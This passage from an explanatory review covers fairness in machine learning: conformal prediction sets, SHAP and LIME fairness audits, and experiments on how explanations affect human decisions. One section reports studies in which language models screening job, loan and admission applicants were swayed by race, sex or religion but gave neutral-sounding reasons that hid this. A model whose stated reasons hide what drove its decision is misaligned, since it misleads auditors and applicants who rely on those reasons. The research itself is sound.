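In all three tasks, separate thresholds narrowed the coverage gap and widened the benefit gap. Cresswell and colleagues explain this by the length of the sets. If a model is less accurate for one group, the only way to raise that group's coverage is to add answers to its sets, and longer sets are less useful. Someone who picks at random from a set will be right 28% of the time with three answers and 85% coverage, but only 22.5% of the time with four answers and 90% coverage. Real participants did not pick at random, but earlier research had found that people do best when a set contains a single answer.

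In the photo task, the model was 22 percentage points more accurate for the age group it found easiest than for the one it found hardest. Participants also found young people's photos easiest, and the sets helped them most on those photos. Compared with no help, sets built with a single threshold for all age groups raised the odds of a right answer on older people's photos by 8%, but sets built with a separate threshold for each group lowered them by 9%.

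Neither of those figures for older people was statistically significant, nor were most of the estimates for single age groups. The photo task had four groups, so participants saw fewer photos from each. Chance also tends to exaggerate the largest ratio, like other gaps between the best and worst groups, though this should affect every type of set. Separate thresholds did worse than one threshold in all three tasks, but that would happen one time in eight even if the two were equally good.

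The tasks were also stand-ins for high-stakes work. Participants learned the right answer after each question, whereas a loan officer waits a year or more to learn how a loan turned out. A doctor with years of training might use a long list of diagnoses better than an online volunteer uses a long list of occupations.

A benefit gap also differs from a gap in final accuracy. Suppose officers working alone are right about 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and prediction sets raise these figures to 82% and 75%. The ratio between the groups' gains, measured in the odds of being right, is 1.76. This is worse than any ratio in the experiment, but the accuracy gap has fallen from 20 points to 7. An auditor should therefore report the ratio along with each group's accuracy with and without the sets.

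### Equal set sizes

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising average set size across groups instead of coverage. Across their experiments, gaps in benefit between groups were larger when set sizes differed more, and showed no clear relation to differences in coverage.

Their results include two exceptions. In the biography task, the average-k sets differed in size by only 0.01 between men and women, but the ratio was 1.34, about as high as with separate thresholds. In the photo task, the average-k sets differed more in size between groups than the sets from one threshold, but had a smaller benefit gap. Much of the overall pattern comes from separate thresholds, which had by far the largest size gaps in every task. The experiment is better evidence against relying on equal coverage than it is for relying on equal set sizes.

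Groups with the same average set size can still differ in ways that matter to the person deciding. If every set for group A has two answers, while half of group B's sets have one answer and half have three, both averages are two, but the officer gets a single answer only for group B. Cresswell and colleagues therefore suggest that another possible standard is to equalise how often each group gets a single answer.

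Differences in the groups' make-up can also mislead an auditor. Suppose 80% of group A but only 40% of group B work in occupations that are easy to identify, and the average set sizes for biographies are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy occupations | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Hard occupations | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| All occupations | 1.68 | 2.28 |

Group A has shorter sets overall but longer sets within each kind of occupation. In a second paper, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in real biographies at several coverage levels and found 20 with a simple scoring rule. When they reweighted the data to make the men and women more comparable, two remained.

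A lender generally can't equalise both coverage and set size across groups. *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* proves this under fairly mild conditions, and likens the result to Chouldechova's and Kleinberg's proofs about error rates. Suppose that at 90% coverage the sets average 1.5 answers in group A and 2.5 in group B. To give both groups an average of two, the lender must lengthen group A's sets and shorten group B's, which raises group A's coverage above 90% and lowers group B's below it. The lender could keep group B's coverage at 90% by giving both groups an average of 2.5 answers, but that would make the sets less useful for group A without helping group B.

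How much this conflict matters depends on the model and the scoring rule. When Gao and colleagues used the same collection of biographies with a different model and a simpler rule, sets averaged barely more than one answer. Switching to separate thresholds typically changed a group's average set size by 0.005, compared with 0.17 on the photos. An organisation may therefore gain more by improving its model for the harder group than by choosing between equal coverage and equal size.

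### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are expensive, so they can compare only a few methods. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with language models and gave them each question with and without a prediction set. Cresswell and colleagues paid £1,500 for 30,000 human answers, while the cheapest of the new experiments cost about a dollar for 60,000 model answers.

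To check the stand-ins, Liu and colleagues repeated the three earlier tasks. This table gives the largest ratio between groups' gains.

| Task | People, one threshold | People, separate thresholds | Models, one threshold | Models, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Recordings | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

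Separate thresholds also widened the benefit gap in every task when language models made the decisions, but by very different amounts than with people. The harm almost disappeared on biographies and was far larger than for people on recordings. With one threshold, recordings had the smallest benefit gap of any task when people decided and the largest when models did. The models may be useful for choosing which methods to test on people, as Liu and colleagues intend, but an auditor shouldn't use them to estimate how much harm a method will do.

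Liu and colleagues then used the models to compare five methods on these tasks and a fourth, predicting people's income bracket from census data. They were most interested in label clustering, which sets thresholds by answer instead of by group. In the emotion task, a developer might put the emotions that the model recognises easily in one cluster and the rest in another, and calibrate each cluster separately. The same thresholds then apply to male and female speakers. The method guarantees that, for each cluster, at least 90% of the people whose true answer is in that cluster will have that answer in their set.

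They also prove a limit on how far average set sizes can differ between two groups. The gap can be no larger than the sum of three quantities:

- how much set sizes vary between answers in the same cluster
- how much average set size varies between clusters
- how much set sizes differ between the two groups among people with the same true answer

Putting all the answers in one cluster, which is the same as using one threshold, makes the variation within the cluster large. With many clusters, each threshold depends on few cases, so set sizes vary more between clusters. Two clusters gave the smallest size gap on both the biographies and the recordings. However, the difference between groups with the same true answer was generally the largest of the three quantities, and clustering can't remove it if the model is worse at recognising, say, fear in men's voices.

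Label clustering and backward conformal prediction had the smallest benefit gaps on average. Backward conformal prediction limits the size of each set and accepts a weaker coverage guarantee. Its sets were still longer than those from label clustering (for biographies, 2.5 answers compared with 1.75), and they improved accuracy less. Liu and colleagues prefer label clustering because a tool that barely helps anyone will also have a small benefit gap.

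In all four tasks, methods with more equal set sizes tended to have smaller benefit gaps, and methods with more equal coverage tended to have larger ones. This supports the advice to equalise set sizes, but nobody has yet tested label clustering or the backward method on people. The language models were small or fairly old, and a much stronger model might rely on the sets less than a person would.

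### Why coverage still matters

Coverage still matters despite these results. With one threshold in the photo task, participants read that the sets had 90% coverage, but actual coverage differed by more than 11 points between age groups. Participants lost only a penny's bonus for each wrong answer, but a doctor who believed such a claim might rule out an illness because it was missing from the set, and would make that mistake more often for some patients than for others.

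Equal coverage for each group may not prevent this, because each group's coverage is calculated over people with different outcomes. In this invented example, both groups have 90% coverage.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who default | 50% | 25% |
| Coverage among people who repay | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage among people who default | 80% | 60% |

The lender's sets leave out the true answer for 20% of defaulters in group A and 40% in group B. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes requiring equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome, much as equalized odds requires equal error rates. It finds that this requirement is generally incompatible with equal coverage for each group as a whole.

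A lender can also limit the gap instead of eliminating it. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) adapts definitions such as equal opportunity to prediction sets. For example, a lender might require that, among people who do repay, the share whose set includes the favourable answer, "repays", differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. The method raises the threshold for "repays" until the gap is small enough. Srinivasan and colleagues note that it does not need to know an applicant's group when it makes the prediction, which avoids some of the legal problems with separate thresholds. But raising a threshold can only make sets longer, and in the extreme case every set includes "repays", so the officer learns nothing from seeing it there.

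Gao and colleagues propose a more recent method, Tilted Mondrian, in their second paper. "Mondrian" is the technical name for calibrating groups separately. The method keeps the coverage guarantee for each group and tries to reduce the coverage gaps that this guarantee can hide. In the biographies, for instance, men and women could each have 90% coverage overall while female surgeons had much lower coverage than male surgeons.

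The method first uses a separate sample to find which sex has lower coverage in each occupation. It then lowers that sex's scores for the occupation, so that the occupation appears in more of their sets, and raises the other sex's scores. It rejects any adjustment that reduces coverage by more than one point for the better-covered sex in any occupation. Finally, it calibrates men and women separately on new data, which restores the guarantee for each.

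| Data | Groups | Largest coverage gap before | Largest coverage gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, by occupation | Men and women | 16.1 points | 9.0 points |
| Census occupations, by education | Men and women | 3.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Census incomes, by education | Race | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Time-use survey, by employment | Men and women | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |

The sets for the biographies grew by only 0.012 answers on average. The improvement is limited because a group's overall coverage stays fixed, so a gain in one occupation requires losses in others. Suppose surgeons make up 4% of the women, and women have better coverage than men in occupations that make up another 40%. Lowering women's coverage by one point in those occupations could raise coverage for female surgeons by ten points. Male surgeons could also lose one point, so the gap could close by at most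 11 points.

A version of Tilted Mondrian aimed at set sizes cut the largest size gap by about a fifth in the two census tasks but hardly changed it in the biographies. The researchers did not test either version on people. Both versions use a person's group when making the prediction, so an American lender would face the same risk of a disparate-treatment claim as with separate thresholds.

An organisation that wants to use prediction sets could first decide the lowest coverage it will accept for any group, which should be higher when leaving out the true answer is dangerous. It could then test the methods that meet this minimum with the people who will use them, measure how accurate their decisions are for each group, and choose the method whose lowest group accuracy is highest. If every method that meets the minimum gives a group sets too long to be useful, the model isn't accurate enough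 for that group, and changing the thresholds won't fix that.

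## Using explanations to look for unfair treatment

Feature attributions can give clues about where a model's mistakes come from, which a developer needs to know to make the model more accurate for one group. An auditor can also use attributions to check whether race or sex affects scores directly, spot inputs that may be proxies for either, and work out how much each input adds to a gap between groups.

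A contribution from race is the easiest result to interpret. If race adds five points to some applicants' scores, the lender's model uses race, and the lender may be breaking the law. The auditor can conclude much less from a contribution of zero.

### Why a zero for race proves little

Suppose Ana's lender adds the applicant's postcode as a fourth input to its model, and the model raises the score by ten points if the postcode is in the north of the city. The model doesn't use race, so SHAP, as developers usually run it, gives race a contribution of zero for everybody. But 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north.

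Take 100 applicants from each group who would all repay and who would all score 15% without the new input. Those in the north now score 25%, which is above the lender's 20% cutoff, so it refuses 80 people in group A and 20 in group B. The false positive rates are 80% and 20%, and race still has a contribution of zero. (A less common version of SHAP, which accounts for correlations between inputs, can give race some of the credit, because knowing people's race helps to predict where they live.)

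The attributions do show that postcode matters, so the auditor knows to check where people in each group live. She can also train a second model to predict race from the lender's inputs, since several inputs that each look harmless may identify a group when combined. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, ran this test on four datasets and could predict who belonged to the minority group better than chance in all four.

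In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) showed that a model's predictions can differ between men and women even when an explanation gives sex a contribution of zero. Their first model, trained on census income data, predicted high incomes at rates that differed by 19.3 percentage points between men and women. They then trained a version whose predictions did not depend on sex. The contribution of sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only to 18.4 points, and the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people. The second model relied more on marital status and family relationship, which are proxies for sex.

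Another model, trained to close the gap, did use sex. The contributions of sex and family relationship almost exactly cancelled out those of the other inputs. An auditor who required sex to contribute nothing would have approved the model with the 18-point gap and rejected the one that came closest to demographic parity.

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and found that some treated low importance for a protected characteristic as a guarantee of demographic parity. They point out that low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for any fairness definition that compares groups. It may not be desirable either, because a model that uses people's group membership can adjust for differences between groups, such as richer students' ability to retake a university admissions test.

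### Which inputs contribute to a gap

Begley and colleagues' main proposal was to explain the gap between groups instead of individual scores. They use the same averaging method as SHAP, but the total they divide among the inputs is

average score in group A − average score in group B

When the score is a weighted sum, as in Ana's case, each input's contribution to the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages for that input.

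| Input | Group A average | Group B average | Effect on score | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £31,000 | £35,000 | −1 point per £1,000 | 4 points |
| Missed payments | 0.75 | 0.5 | +4 points each | 1 point |
| Years of credit history | 6 | 7 | −1 point each | 1 point |
| Lives in the north | 80% | 20% | +10 points | 6 points |
| Race | | | None | 0 points |

Group A's average score is 12 points higher, and half of that comes from postcode. The auditor can check this by shuffling the postcodes at random among all applicants, so that the same share of each group has a northern postcode. The gap then falls to 6 points. In a more complex model, the effect of shuffling one input can depend on which others she has already shuffled, so the method averages over every order of shuffling.

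Unlike the contribution of race alone, the total can't fall unless the gap does. But the auditor could have measured that gap without any explanation, so the method adds only the breakdown. She also needs to know each applicant's group, even if the model isn't given it. To break down a gap in false positive rates, she needs outcomes as well, because she can't work out from attributions alone how often the model is wrong.

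The contributions measured for each input may be partly due to chance. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, developed statistical tests for these contributions that run faster than the bootstrap. On the census income data, they found that age, working hours and marital status produced the gap between men and women. Begley and colleagues had also found a large contribution from marital status, but it contributed more to their model's accuracy than any other input did. Removing it might narrow the gap but make the predictions worse for everyone, so it helps to compare each input's contribution to the gap with its contribution to accuracy.

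This method also doesn't account for how the inputs affect one another. If jobs in the north pay less, part of the four points attributed to income is an effect of where people live. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes an alternative that divides the gap among causal paths, such as race to postcode to income to score. That would answer the auditor's question better, but she would need a causal model that, as with counterfactual fairness, she couldn't fully check.

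### When an explanation fits one group less well

The explanations discussed so far have described the model correctly. But LIME and similar methods approximate the model with a simpler one, which may match it well for one group and badly for another. One measure of this match, called fidelity, is the share of people for whom both models give the same answer.

Balagopalan and colleagues proved how these errors distort a fairness audit. For a person x, let B(x) be the lender's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let E(x) be the answer from the explanation's simpler model. The residual r(x) is the difference between them, so

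E(x) = B(x) + r(x)

Averaging both sides over everyone in a group gives

explanation's approval rate = model's approval rate + mean residual

This holds for each group, so subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives the theorem:

gap in the explanation − gap in the model = mean residual in A − mean residual in B

Suppose the model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
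|---|---|---|---|
| Model's approval rate | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Mean residual | −5 points | +10 points | −15 points |
| Explanation's approval rate | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

An auditor who studied only the explanation would report a gap of 5 points instead of 20.

An explanation can hide a gap in approval rates even if its fidelity is equal for both groups, because fidelity doesn't measure the direction of the errors. Suppose the model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the explanation's predictions differ from the model's decisions for 10% of each group. Its fidelity is 90% for both. But if all of those errors turn approvals into refusals in group A and refusals into approvals in group B, the explanation shows a 50% approval rate for both groups. An auditor can avoid the problem by measuring the gap from the model's own decisions, which she would need anyway to calculate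 the residuals.

### How large the fidelity gaps are

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and defendants. Their main results are that fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below average for the worst-served group. Some of their detailed results are worse than the 7% figure suggests. These are the results for neural networks, in percentage points.

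| Data | Groups | LIME, gap between groups | LIME, worst group below average | Decision tree, gap between groups | Decision tree, worst group below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 20.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 12.2 | 21.4 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

When LIME explained logistic regression, a much simpler model, no gap between groups exceeded 2.4 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. In the income data, the figures imply that this group was men, who make up about two-thirds of the dataset.

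SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used every input, because the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up exactly to the model's score. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as developers often do to keep explanations short.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) were less favourable to SHAP in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*. They tested six methods on three datasets and found that SHAP was among the most likely to give explanations of unequal quality. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Dai and colleagues checked whether the inputs an explanation ranked highest were the most important. One of their tests slightly changed all the inputs except the top-ranked ones, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is right. Contributions can add up to the correct score and still rank the inputs badly. They also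 found that unequal quality was more common when the model was complex.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used LIME and 20,000 simulated people to test whether explanations are worse for groups with less data. They found that other problems could matter far more than the amount of data.

| Problem in the data | Largest fidelity gap |
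|---|---|
| Few people from one group | 1.6 points |
| A missing input that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |
| Training data that cover only part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| An input that relates to the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |

The last problem would arise if, for example, longer working hours meant a lower risk of default in one group but not in the other. The gap was smaller when the neural network's inputs included each person's group. In the real census data, a network trained on equal numbers of men and women still had a fidelity gap of about seven or eight points. Collecting more records from one group therefore won't necessarily make its explanations as good as the other group's.

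Attempts to narrow the gaps between groups have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME's simple models with more weight on the cases those models had got wrong. With neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of one or two points remained. Training the decision trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. On the intensive-care data, using only ten inputs that carried little information about sex brought the gaps in agreement down to 0.6 points or less.

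More recent research looks beyond fidelity to whether a model makes decisions about similar people from different groups for similar reasons. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the 2026 survey by Popoola and Sheppard, describes several methods for testing this. One matches similar people from different groups and compares their attributions. Another changes only a person's group and penalises the model during training if the attributions change. These methods could reveal, for example, that a lender approves two applicants who differ only in their group but counts debt more heavily against one. Comparing approval rates would miss this difference, which might lead the lender to reject only that applicant if both later had more debt.

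### Whether language models disclose their reasons

Some employers now use language models to screen job applicants, and these models can write reasons for each decision in ordinary sentences. An auditor might hope to find any influence of race or sex by reading those reasons.

An auditor can use pairs of applications to test whether a model's explanations reveal unfair treatment. Suppose she gives a model 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the name so that it suggests a white candidate in one version and a Black candidate in the other. The model changes its decision on 80 of them. It selects 60 people for interview only under the Black-sounding name and 20 only under the white-sounding name, so the interview rate is four percentage points higher with the Black-sounding names. She then reads the model's explanations in those 80 cases to see how many mention race.

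In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test and applied it to hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They called an influence undisclosed if it was statistically significant and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. In hiring, they found undisclosed effects of about three to five points in favour of women and of Black candidates. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a reason for refusal in one version and as acceptable in the other.

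In many other cases, the models mentioned sex or race too often for the influence to count as undisclosed. These mentions don't prove the models were honest, because a model that dismissed sex as "not a factor" also counted as having mentioned it. The effects are also uncertain, since about a third of those the researchers detected across the three tasks had 95% intervals that included zero.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger effects. The models they tested showed little bias in simple hiring tasks when told not to discriminate. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. The models gave neutral-sounding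 reasons for these decisions.

Hiding names may not be enough to prevent bias. In the same study, Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or from a mostly white one such as Georgetown, and this produced bias. The difference shrank when they neutralised the signals for race inside the model, which suggests that race was part of the reason, although a college can also suggest other things about a candidate, such as prestige. In all their tests, neutralising the signals for race and sex reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points.

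Other studies found that stated reasons were unreliable too. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models. It found that bias in the written reasoning was only moderately related to bias in the answers, with correlations below 0.6 in most cases. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compared the influences on models' answers that their explanations implied with those measured by changing the questions, and found cases in which the explanations hid social bias.

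Studies disagree on how often language models are biased in hiring. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender for any model it tested. An employer therefore has to test its own model with its own instructions and job descriptions, since Karvonen and Marks found that such details could change the result. It should compare the model's decisions across groups, whatever reasons the model gives.

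### Whether an explanation can certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard claim that methods such as SHAP and LIME can never certify that a model reasons fairly. These methods examine a model only by feeding it cases and recording its outputs. Two models can produce the same outputs for every case an auditor tries, and therefore get the same explanations, even if only one is fair. Deck and colleagues also describe studies showing that developers can manipulate explanations to hide a model's bias.

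The logic is sound, but the same limit applies to any test of a model's answers, because no test can rule out different behaviour on cases outside it. Error rates calculated from the lender's actual decisions are stronger evidence, because those decisions are what the auditor wants to judge. An explanation audit can find unfairness but can't show that there is none, which is a more accurate description than Popoola and Sheppard's claim that it gives a "lower bound" on fairness.

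Their definition of fair reasoning requires that people who are alike in every relevant input get similar explanations whatever their group, and it excludes proxies from the relevant inputs. The auditor therefore also has to make the difficult choice of whether an input such as postcode is relevant or a proxy.

Some of the survey's evidence is wrong or inconsistent. Begley and colleagues used the census income and COMPAS data to study how to divide a fairness gap among inputs, but Popoola and Sheppard describe their paper as a study of healthcare predictions that found less faithful explanations for minority patients. They repeat this supposed finding in their account of why explanations fail minority groups. Balagopalan and colleagues and Dai and colleagues do provide evidence that explanation quality differs between groups, although the worst-served group isn't always a minority. Popoola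 and Sheppard also write that Anders and colleagues "proved an impossibility result", but later say that the same work contains only specific constructions and no universal theorem. The argument about certification doesn't depend on either citation.

Deck and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion, that explanations are one tool among many. They ask anyone who claims that explanations improve fairness to specify the method, the definition of fairness and who benefits. For example, a lender could say that it used SHAP to find which inputs contribute to the gap in refusal rates, so that its developers can look for better ones. Saying only that SHAP makes its lending fair would not be specific enough.

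### Models simple enough to read

A lender can avoid fidelity gaps by using a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a short list of rules or a points-based scorecard. Deck and colleagues cite Rudin's 2019 argument for doing this in high-stakes decisions. An explanation that differs from the model must be wrong about some cases, and one that never differed could replace the model. The decision trees in Balagopalan and colleagues' tests had fidelity gaps because they were imitating another model, so a lender that made its decisions with the tree itself would have no such gaps.

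An auditor can also read such a model directly. She would see that Ana's lender adds ten points for living in the north, and could ask what justifies it. But she would need data on where each group lives to know that the rule affects group A four times as often, and data on repayment to know how many good borrowers it excludes.

The main argument against simple models is that complex ones are often more accurate. If a scorecard makes more mistakes about group B, applicants in that group may lose more from those mistakes than they gain from a clearer explanation. The lender can check for this by training both kinds of model and comparing their error rates in each group on the same held-out cases. If the scorecard does as well as the complex model for every group, the lender has little reason to use a model it can't interpret.

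## Showing explanations to the people who decide

The main hope behind showing explanations to decision makers is that they will notice when the model has a bad reason for flagging somebody, override it in those cases and follow it in the rest. For example, a loan officer who sees that a postcode added ten points to an applicant's score can disregard them. In 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argued that explanations would help doctors most with systematic errors such as bias, because random errors are much harder to spot. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

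Experiments on this idea measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people think the model is fair, how often they override it, and whether they override it in the right cases. Suppose Ana's lender flags 100 people in group A, 25 of whom would repay. Without explanations, the loan officer approves 20 of them anyway, and five of the 20 repay. After seeing explanations that mention postcode, the officer decides the model is unfair and approves 40, of whom ten repay. Overrides have doubled, adding five borrowers who repay and 15 who default. A quarter of the approved applicants still repay, the same share as among all 100 flagged people, so the officer is choosing no better than at random.

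### More overrides, but no better ones

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured all three outcomes. They recruited 600 people online and asked them to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations from a model, eight of which were right and six wrong. The errors all followed gender stereotypes. The model mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

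A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research". The rest saw highlights on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". Both kinds of highlighting came from real models. The researchers had trained these models on different vocabularies, but they made the same predictions for these 14 people.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
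|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gap between women and men professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants who saw gendered words thought the model was less fair and overrode it more often than those in the job-related condition, by 4.5 percentage points. Across both kinds of explanation, people who gave the model the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. Participants generally overrode more wrong recommendations than right ones. Those who thought the model unfair were no more selective, because they overrode more of both kinds in about the same ratio as everyone else. The small differences in accuracy between the three conditions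 were not statistically significant.

Gendered highlights still halved the gap in errors between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of women professors and 22% of men professors for teachers. With gendered highlights, they made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men. Job-related highlights had the opposite effect, because participants trusted the model more and so repeated more of its stereotyped errors.

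A gap can narrow like this even if people use no judgement. The model was wrong about three of the four women professors and none of the three men, so somebody who never overrode it would have had a gap of 75 points. Somebody who overrode it at random 40% of the time would have been wrong about 55% of the women and 40% of the men, a gap of 15 points, and right about 51% of all the biographies. Somebody who tossed a coin for every biography would have had no gap on average.

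An employer might still welcome a smaller gap at the same accuracy, but that benefit depends on the model being biased in the direction reviewers suspect. Some models, like the one described earlier that Begley and colleagues trained to close an income gap, use sex to correct a disparity. An explanation of that model would highlight sex too, and reviewers who reacted as these participants did would override the model and might bring the disparity back.

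### When the bias comes through a proxy

Words like "husband" are obviously gendered, but many proxies are not. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases in a study of 350 people who predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans. The loans were real, but the researchers invented each borrower's sex and university, assigning sex so that women were less likely to repay. They trained one kind of model that used sex and another that used university, and the second kind disadvantaged people who had been to women's colleges. Among the applicants that participants saw, the models predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay.

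Each participant judged ten applicants, with or without a chart showing how much each input contributed to the prediction. The table shows how the charts changed the results.

| Effect of adding the chart | Model uses sex | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.9 | No significant change |
| Share of women predicted to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
| Women's rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
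| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

Participants who could see that the model used sex recognised that it was unfair, and yet they followed its bias more closely than people who saw no chart. When the model used university, the chart did not make them more suspicious, and they followed the bias in that case too. Some explained a prediction of late payment by writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". When the model used sex, the charts also raised the share of good borrowers whom participants wrongly expected to pay late by seven points. (The paper counts repayment as the "positive" result and so calls this a false negative rate.)

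The gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because the researchers built the data so that women repaid less often than men, and anyone who copied the model's bias therefore became more accurate. A lender whose records understate how often women repay would see the same apparent gain.

Showing people that the model used gender made them override it more in one experiment and less in the other. One possible reason is that gendered words were the only evidence shown in the biographies, whereas sex was one of six inputs in the loan charts. A participant who wanted to ignore sex in the loan charts could still find other reasons to agree with the model, such as the applicant's job or the size of the loan.

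After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model had failed the 80% rule. They also told some of those in the university condition which colleges were mostly for women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. Among those who saw charts based on university, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose by 0.10 after the first warning alone and by 0.16 after both, while accuracy fell by about two points. The warnings did not significantly change this ratio for people who saw no charts.

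These warnings seem mostly to have undone harm caused by the charts. When Goyal and colleagues compared people who had both charts and warnings with people who had neither, they found no significant difference in the ratio. The warnings' own effect is also uncertain. Everybody received at least one between the two rounds, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of practice. Some participants trusted the model even after a warning, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

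Participants made somewhat fairer decisions than the model would have made alone, with or without charts, but the improvement was smaller when they saw the charts. The harm from explanations may also last. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which people who had seen explanations kept making less fair decisions after the researchers removed both the explanations and the predictions.

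### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might catch errors that online volunteers miss. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They assessed two patients unaided and six with predictions from a model. For three of those six, the researchers used deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

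Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. With the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low-density bones. Clinicians working unaided were right 73% of the time.

| Change in accuracy from 73% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
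| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy they lost when using the biased model. The 95% interval on that improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial leaves open whether heatmaps help. But even a seven-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not how they influenced it. To spot the bias, a doctor would have to notice that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bone density falls with age, and guess that the model was using age to predict pneumonia.

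Later medical studies have mostly tested whether explanations help clinicians more than an ordinary model's predictions alone, and their results are mixed. In 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported that a model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66% to 72%, and that adding explanations did not raise it significantly further. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, a model's predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Accuracy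 rose to 88.5% with explanations, but this further increase was not significant.

Clinicians can also like explanations that don't help them much. In 2025, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reported that users found the tool's support for diagnosing genetic conditions useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but that it had little effect on their diagnoses.

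These newer results make it more plausible that a good explanation can raise accuracy by a few points when the model is sound. They don't overturn Jabbour's finding, because they are averages over all patients, and a model can mislead doctors about one group even while average accuracy rises.

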